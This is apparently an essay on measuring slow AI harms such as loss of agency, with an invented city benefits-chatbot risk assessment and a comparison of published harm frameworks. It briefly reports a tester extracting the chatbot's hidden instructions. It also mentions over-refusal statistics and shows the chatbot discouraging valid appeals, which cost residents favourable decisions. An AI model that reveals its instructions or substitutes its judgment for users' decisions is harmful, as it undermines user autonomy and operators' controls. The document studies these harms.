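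When the harm is to society, there may be no individual case to count. The AI Incident Database has an entry on reports that YouTube recommended more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. Paeth and colleagues see a danger to society in this case but are unsure whether any single viewer was harmed. They include such cases, which they say are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

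A fairer test of coverage would use cases that the builders hadn't seen, because builders can always adjust categories until the cases in front of them fit. Reddit users' grief over discontinued AI companions was an unplanned test of this kind for the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had no specific category for such grief.

### What a measure of lost agency would have to show

Nobody can observe agency directly. Social scientists face the same problem with concepts such as poverty and political trust, which they infer from answers, records and behaviour. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought social science's methods to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many disputes about whether an algorithm is fair are really about what "fair" means and whether a chosen number measures it.

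Wallach and colleagues applied the approach to generative AI in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They separate the broad idea that people care about, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting numbers. An evaluation can go wrong between any two of these. For loss of agency, the broad idea is that people stop running their own lives. HumanAgencyBench defines agency as a capacity of people, but its instrument scores models' responses. Disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it differs from reduced agency, so quoting their rates as rates of lost agency changes the definition after the measurement.

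The word "autonomy" causes similar trouble in incident data. Jiao and colleagues apply it to the student whom police handcuffed over a bag of crisps, because he lost his liberty. For the 14-year-old who died after months of using a Character.AI chatbot, they code the harm as loss of life and the failure behind it as overreliance or misleading design. Both decisions follow their codebook, but a researcher who searched the data for autonomy harms would find only the handcuffing, even though the boy had come to depend on a chatbot.

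Even if trained coders applied the autonomy label with perfect consistency, they would still mostly be counting losses of rights and freedoms. A better search would use the code for overreliance or misleading design, which Jiao and colleagues assigned to 146 incidents. Only 49 of those also have a psychological harm code, so searching by psychological harm would miss most of them too.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several parts. The table applies five of them to loss of agency.

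| Part | Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything important about lost agency? | Sharma and colleagues rate single conversations, which leaves out habits that form over many |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of lost agency? | In the Claude study, ratings rose with signs of dependence, but the same model rated both |
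| Discriminant validity | Does it stay separate from different things, such as sadness or arrest? | The autonomy category of Jiao and colleagues combines lost liberty with manipulation |
| Predictive validity | Do people with high scores later find it harder to decide alone? | Sharma and colleagues did not follow users over time |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people start to use the measure? | A developer could raise a model's score with reminders that the choice is the user's |

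One study could fill several of these gaps. Researchers would collect full chat histories from regular chatbot users who agreed to share them, and rate each user for signs of handing decisions over to the chatbot. Separately, they would give the same users realistic decisions to make without a chatbot, such as whether to appeal against a refused benefit, and record whether each user could explain the choice in terms of what mattered to them. If the ratings were valid, they would predict the results of this task better than they predicted mood or income. Repeating the task a year later would test whether the ratings predicted any decline.

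Even then, people would disagree about the definition. Some would say that a claimant who sensibly delegates every benefits question to an accurate chatbot has lost nothing. Measurement can't settle this, but an explicit definition at least shows which view a given number is based on.

### Do taxonomies improve decisions?

People build harm taxonomies partly so that developers will notice problems in time to prevent them. No published study appears to have shown that using one leads to safer products or better release decisions. Mengesha and colleagues write that there are no validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment.

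The closest evidence comes from *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for people writing prompts for new AI applications. The tool compares the prompt with reports in the AI Incident Database and shows related news stories. A language model then suggests how people might use the application, whom it could affect and what harm it could do, and the user can edit or add to these suggestions.

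In an early study with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts. In a later study with 42 people, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. They also said they paid more attention to the people affected and to less immediate harms, which is encouraging for identifying slow harms in particular.

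Listing harms is easier than ranking them. When raters judged 895 unique harms from the Farsight research, their average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Kappa can be low because most answers fall at one level, so these figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Still, a team could finish with a longer list of harms and no shared view of which to deal with first. The study also didn't follow any applications to release, so it can't show whether participants changed what they built.

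In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign product teams to use either a harm taxonomy or their usual compliance checklist. Outside testers who didn't know which method each team had used would then examine the products, and researchers would track complaints for a year. The test would be expensive but not especially complicated, and a large company could run it with its existing teams.

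To test whether a taxonomy predicts harm, researchers must fix the predictions in advance. The OWASP analysis compares an expert ranking with a large set of recorded incidents, which is a good check on the ranking but not a forecast. The Delphi panel's estimates could serve as a forecast, since they cover a stated five-year period. In 2030, researchers could check whether the risks the experts rated highest had done the most damage. However, the experts gave estimates for two imagined policy scenarios, and events may not match either.

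Scoring such predictions by incident counts would also be misleading. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a count mixes how harmful a system is with how many people use it and how readily people report problems. Suppose reports of wrong benefits advice rise from 50 to 100 a year while the number of people asking chatbots about benefits rises from 1 million to 4 million. A forecast of "more harm from benefits advice" would match the higher total, even though the rate of reports per person had halved and the danger to each claimant had not grown.

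Their method therefore estimates harm and use separately and compares how fast each is growing. When the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, or experts can't agree on a range, they recommend giving no estimate. Most slow harms would probably get no estimate for now. For example, researchers could perhaps estimate how many people ask chatbots for decisions every day, but they have no agreed way to count how many of those people have become worse at deciding.

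## Using a taxonomy in a risk assessment

A taxonomy becomes useful when someone uses it to decide what to measure and what to change. In the following example of how this could work, the city and all its figures, including the results, are invented.

The city plans a chatbot to advise residents on benefits and expects it to have 200,000 conversations a month. Staff at the benefits office will still decide every claim, and they refuse about 2,000 a month. The chatbot opens on 1 March in five of the city's ten districts, picked at random, and is due to open in the other five on 1 September.

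### What the compliance checklist catches

The project team starts with five checks: accuracy, bias, privacy, security, and whether the chatbot tells people that it is an AI. Testers ask it 1,000 questions with known answers. It gets 40 wrong, 22 of them because it uses last year's savings limit. It makes more mistakes in the city's second language than in the first. The chatbot also stores details of users' incomes for two years, with no clear reason. One tester gets it to reveal its hidden instructions, and the text-message version never says that it is an AI.

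All of this is worth finding. The outdated savings limit cost the earlier claimant €900, and fixing it doesn't require a theory of harm. After two weeks of work, the chatbot answers 99% of the questions correctly and passes. Even then, if one conversation in 100 contains a wrong answer, that is 2,000 of the 200,000 conversations each month.

The checks cover single answers and a few settings, but not what claimants do after reading an answer, whether they would notice a mistake, or what happens to people who never use the chatbot.

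### Who is affected, and how

The team then lists everyone the chatbot could affect. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a guide for product teams, suggests considering bystanders, institutions that deal with the system, and future generations. The city's list includes claimants who use the chatbot, neighbours who receive its answers second-hand, caseworkers, local advice centres and the benefits office. It also includes claimants who never use the chatbot, because the city might cut its phone line if most people stop calling.

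Microsoft's guide also has sentence templates for describing a harm, one each for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. The template for intended use is the most helpful here, because people can lose agency or stop checking facts while the chatbot works as planned. The team also reads through a broad taxonomy to look for harms it has missed, as Khan and Prithula recommend.

The team writes a causal path for each of the three slow harms:

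- **Loss of agency:** A claimant asks whether to appeal against a refusal. The chatbot replies that most appeals fail and that they take four months. The claimant drops the idea without thinking about their own reasons for appealing, and the deadline passes. After several exchanges like this, the claimant asks the chatbot what to do before considering the question at all.
- **Epistemic degradation:** The chatbot is usually right, so residents stop opening the official guidance and paste its answers into group chats. The savings limit changes in January, but the chatbot gives the old figure for three more weeks. The old figure spreads, and hardly anyone looks it up.
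- **Erosion of institutional trust:** Claimants who relied on the old figure get refusal letters. They decide that the office changes its rules arbitrarily, and their relatives don't bother to apply.

### Indicators and comparisons

Each path needs a measurement and something to compare it with. It also helps to write down the most likely innocent explanation in advance.

| Harm | Indicator | Comparison | Innocent explanation |
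|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of agency | Appeals per 100 refusals, and claimants' reasons for appealing or not | Districts with and without the chatbot, before and after launch | The chatbot discourages only hopeless appeals |
| Epistemic degradation | Claimants' understanding of the rules, and whether they check the guidance after a rule changes | The same districts, including residents who don't use the chatbot | People check less but know the rules better |
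| Erosion of institutional trust | Confidence in the benefits office, and the share of its decisions overturned on appeal | The same districts, before and after launch | The office has become less reliable, so distrust is deserved |

The transcripts can provide an earlier warning of harm to people's agency. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call GPT-5.6 Terra's advice to turn down a job "decision substitution". The city could count how often its chatbot tells people whether to appeal and how often it helps them weigh the question. It would have these figures within a week, long before any appeal deadlines passed.

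Surveys are slower and less precise. If the team interviews 500 claimants in each half of the city, the difference between the two percentages has a margin of error of about six points, so the survey would probably miss a three-point fall in confidence. But the city has few alternatives. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and providers' data for harms that are too diffuse or private for people to report.

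### Borrowing a rate from another chatbot

Before launch, the city has no conversations of its own to study. Someone on the team suggests using 0.076%, the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in conversations with Claude. For the city's chatbot, that would mean:

200,000 × 0.00076 = 152 conversations a month

The rate may not apply to the city's chatbot. It comes from a week of general consumer use, and the worst cases involved users who thought people were spying on them, a subject that seldom comes up in questions about housing benefit. The city's rate could be much lower for that reason, or higher because people facing eviction may be more vulnerable than the average Claude user. It could also differ because the city's chatbot has its own instructions and may run on a different model.

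The figure also measures the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and it concerns false beliefs, which aren't the problem when a claimant drops an appeal after an accurate answer. The study's 0.88% rate for moderate or severe action distortion potential is a closer match and would give 1,760 conversations a month.

The city would do better to measure its own rate after launch, but a small sample won't be enough. If the true rate is 0.076%, there is a 47% chance that 1,000 random conversations contain no severe cases. The team would have to read about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A language model could screen all 200,000 monthly conversations, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 200 false alarms a month on top of 152 real cases. A caseworker could probably check that many by hand.

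### Severity, a threshold and a review date

Before launch, three people from different departments estimate how many residents each harm would affect in a year. Each person divides 100 points among five levels, as in the expert survey by MIT FutureTech and its partners, but here the levels are numbers of people. The table shows the averages.

| Harm | Under 10 | 10–99 | 100–999 | 1,000–9,999 | 10,000 or more | Chance of 1,000 or more |
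|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of agency | 20 | 35 | 30 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Epistemic degradation | 15 | 30 | 35 | 17 | 3 | 20% |
| Erosion of institutional trust | 45 | 30 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 8% |

The team keeps the whole distribution instead of an average score. It had already agreed to act before launch on any harm with at least a 10% chance of affecting 1,000 or more people. Agency and epistemic degradation meet this threshold, so the chatbot now gives the deadline and an adviser's phone number whenever someone asks about an appeal. Every answer also links to the official rule and shows when the rule last changed.

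Trust falls just below the threshold, but the three raters gave it 2%, 4% and 18%. People often disagree about severity, so the team asks the third rater to explain. This rater remembers an earlier scandal over repayment letters, which the other two had never heard of. The team decides to survey trust from the first month.

All these ratings are guesses, and three other people would produce different ones. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) discusses a guide for situations like this, when nobody can estimate likelihood or severity with confidence. The guide advises policymakers to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the capacity to adapt. For the city, this means keeping the phone line staffed and making sure the office can cope if it has to switch the chatbot off, both of which are useful even if the ratings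 are badly wrong.

Finally, the team sets a review for late August. It decides that the chatbot will not open in the remaining districts if appeals have fallen by more than one per 100 refusals, relative to the districts without the chatbot, unless the share of appeals that succeed has risen.

### What the review finds

By late August, each half of the city has had about 6,000 refusals. In the districts with the chatbot, appeals have fallen from 11 per 100 refusals before launch to 9. In the other districts, the rate has stayed at 12. The relevant change is the fall of 2 per 100, or about 120 appeals. Comparing 9 with 12 would exaggerate the effect, because the chatbot districts already had a lower rate before launch.

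The fall in appeals would be good news if the chatbot had discouraged only hopeless ones. Before launch, 40% of appeals in these districts succeeded. At the old rate of appeal, there would have been 660 appeals and about 264 successes. If only hopeless appeals had disappeared, those 264 successes would have remained among the 540 appeals actually made, and the success rate would have risen to 49%. It is still 40%, or 216 successes, so about 48 people probably missed out on a decision in their favour.

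The accuracy test could not have caught this, because the chatbot was right that most appeals fail. The number of appeals doesn't measure agency by itself, so the team phones 200 people who didn't appeal and asks why. A claimant who couldn't face another four months of waiting has made a decision, but one who says only that the chatbot advised against appealing may not have. The team also checks for local causes, because with ten districts, the closure of one busy advice centre could explain much of the gap.

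The result exceeds the limit, so the city postpones the second launch until December and rewrites the answer about appeals. The chatbot now asks why the office refused the claim and what the claimant hopes to achieve before it mentions success rates. If the chatbot also led 300 eligible people to claim for the first time, the city should report this next to the 48. Although it might not comfort those 48 people, Mengesha and colleagues would subtract any harm the system prevents from the harm it causes.

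At later reviews, the city will have to distinguish changes in the chatbot's effect from growth in its use. If dropped appeals rise only because more people use the chatbot, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that limits on access or deployment may work best. If the number per conversation rises, the city has to find out what in the chatbot's answers is causing the harm.

### Three published tools

Organisations that want to do something similar can start from published tools. Microsoft's *Types of harm* is a list for product teams, with questions and an example for each harm. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, adapted Microsoft's list for regulators in their *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023). Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*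 (2025) describes the framework the company's own teams use.

| Tool | Closest places for the slow harms | Factors in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Overreliance on automation, skill degradation, misinformation | Severity, scale, probability, frequency |
| SCSP and JHUAPL | Loss of autonomy, skills atrophy, misinformation, erosion of democracy | Scale, scope, disproportionality, duration, probability, frequency, lack of detectability, lack of optionality |
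| Anthropic | Individual autonomy, psychological impacts, societal impacts | Likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution, feasibility of mitigation |

Microsoft's tool is the easiest to start with because of its questions. One is how a technology might interact with trusted sources of information, which could lead the city to notice that its chatbot doesn't link to the guidance. Another is how people could contest a decision. Each type of harm gets a low, moderate or high rating, which Microsoft describes as qualitative and meant for setting priorities. But duration isn't one of the four factors, so a harm that lasts an afternoon could get the same rating as one that lasts for years.

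SCSP and JHUAPL fix this by separating sudden harm from harm that continues at a low level, and by including lack of detectability as a factor, which suits any harm that victims don't notice. They also tell regulators to assess benefits in parallel and to ask whether many small harms add up. Their definition of lost autonomy is less helpful. It covers involuntary thoughts or feelings, and actions that are uncharacteristic or against a person's will, so it leaves out a claimant who is happy to let a chatbot decide.

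The arithmetic in SCSP's *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit* can also bury a slow harm. Regulators may score each factor from 1 to 5, turn the four severity factors and the four likelihood factors into two proportional scores, and multiply them. Suppose that "proportional" means a share of the maximum, and that loss of agency gets 14 points out of 20 on both. Its magnitude is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. One suggested next step is to average all the harms in a category. Loss of autonomy shares a category with nine others, including identity theft and harassment. If those nine all get the lowest possible magnitude, 0.04, the category's average is:

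(0.49 + 9 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.085

A regulator who saw only the average would probably not investigate further. However, SCSP and JHUAPL allow weighted averages and recognise that a single harm can justify attention, so a careful user would also look at the highest score. They sensibly warn that a score of 4 doesn't mean exactly twice as much as a 2, but multiplying the scores assumes that it means roughly twice as much.

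A more basic problem is that the scoring advice for psychological harms, including loss of autonomy, rates developers' efforts instead of the harm itself. SCSP recommends a 5 if developers have not systematically addressed unwanted uses and a 1 if they have. A system whose safeguards failed could therefore still get the lowest score for harm.

Anthropic's framework is the shortest of the three and has the clearest category for each slow harm. Individual autonomy, which covers personal decision-making, is one of its five dimensions. Psychological impacts include effects on cognitive functioning, and societal impacts include effects on institutions. The causality and technology contribution factors are also useful because they require an assessor to consider how much of a change is due to the AI. But the framework gives no scale, no thresholds and no worked example about autonomy, so two teams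 could apply it to the city's chatbot and reach opposite conclusions.

### Decisions that changed

In a few documented cases, a review of this kind changed a decision, though most of the accounts come from organisations describing their own work. The clearest refusal came from Microsoft, which, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras. However, the decision came from Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review, which has its own short criteria, and not from the harm list.

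Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a smaller change to Copilot Health, a chatbot for health questions. Reviewers noticed that users often leave out important details, such as a long flight before their calf started to hurt. So the team designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, which is much the same change the city's chatbot needed.

Anthropic credits its framework with stricter enforcement when its models gained the ability to operate computers. It also says thinking about individual and societal impacts helped it cut unnecessary refusals by 45% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows that a harm framework can make a model either more or less restrictive. But Anthropic doesn't say what its teams would have done without the framework, and neither example concerns autonomy.

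Amsterdam's experience is the closest to the invented city's. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, followed the city's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. Over five years, Amsterdam hired consultants, audited the model for bias, corrected it, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. When the city tried the model on real applications, it was still biased and worked no better than caseworkers, and the city shelved it in autumn 2024.

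The pilot may not have been the only reason, because political pressure was also growing. Still, its measured results seem to have mattered more than the years of assessment before them. The recipients had objected much earlier, and listening to them might have saved the city a lot of money. None of these decisions is known to have been made because of a slow harm.

### Short legal lists or broad taxonomies

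The best argument for short legal lists is that authorities can enforce them. A regulator can prove that a company failed to report a death within 15 days, but it would struggle to prove that a company had thought too little about epistemic degradation, and a fine for that would depend largely on the official who imposed it. Auditors can check a short list and reach similar answers, and a small company can afford to follow one.

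Short lists also help teams focus on the worst outcomes. When SCSP announced its framework, Rama Elluru said, "We cannot, nor should we, regulate every AI use case." A team with two weeks to assess 66 harms may spend an hour on each and miss the one that could kill someone.

The argument for broad taxonomies is that people seldom find harms they aren't looking for. Some direct evidence comes from the Netherlands, where government bodies tested a questionnaire called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis et al., 2024) reports on 15 pilots. In some, the algorithm infringed no fundamental right, but the discussion uncovered ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible. The questionnaire alone would not have caught these problems. Straatman and colleagues attribute their discovery to strong moderation and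 the freedom to depart from the questionnaire.

A broad search is also easiest to act on early, when changing a chatbot's answer about appeals takes an afternoon. A slow harm may have affected people for years before it is severe enough to qualify for a legal list.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because an organisation can search widely and then commit to a few measures, as the invented city did. Microsoft's internal catalogue tracks dozens of risks, but only three criteria trigger a Sensitive Uses review: serious effects on someone's legal status or life opportunities, significant physical or psychological injury, and threats to human rights. The company supported more than 450 of these reviews in the year to June 2026. Anthropic also has both kinds of list. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation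 under the Frontier Compliance Framework, and autonomy and institutions under the 2025 framework.

People still disagree about whether companies will do the broad search if no law requires it. Some probably won't, judging by what one company evaluator told Reuel and colleagues. A law could require companies to publish which slow harms they considered, what they measured and what they found, without punishing them for the result. Such a law would be enforceable, but it would produce a lot of paperwork.

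### When the longer list becomes a checklist

Some organisations must complete the FRAIA before they can use certain algorithms, and Straatman and colleagues warn that staff may then treat it as a "checkbox" and write whatever they think the form requires. In the Dutch pilots, participants didn't always know when an answer was good enough, and one attendee didn't know why they were there. The standard five hours was enough for many cases but too short for others.

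Participants, including the sceptics, mostly liked the process. But they had volunteered, and Utrecht University, which developed the questionnaire, helped to run and evaluate the pilots.

Drawing on the same project, Straatman and colleagues recommend a quick scan to decide which algorithms need the full assessment, and a clear purpose and owner for the document. In *FRAIA in Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024), an interview about the pilots, Straatman praises Rotterdam, which scans every algorithm first and makes someone sign off on the results and take responsibility for them. She also advises against letting project managers run the sessions for their own projects. The manager of the city's chatbot, for example, would have an interest in finding that the fall in appeals was harmless.

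Another remedy is to give teams real cases to think about. *RiskLens* (2026) reviews tools that do this, such as Farsight. Another such tool, BLIP, summarises online articles about the undesirable effects of technology. Other tools use language models to invent examples. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) uses this approach to reach developers who doubt that responsible AI concerns them. Invented examples are easier for a team to dismiss, but they may suit slow harms better because few of those make the news.

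Limiting how many harms go forward also helps. A team might read through 66 types in a morning, but it should probably keep no more than five, each with an indicator, a threshold, a date and a person's name. If an item hasn't changed a test or a design after several assessments, the team should consider rewording or dropping it.

Outsiders can check the measurements. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse data on how its model had scored welfare recipients, so the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the data and returned the totals. A local university could check the fall in appeals in the same way, without seeing any claimant's file.
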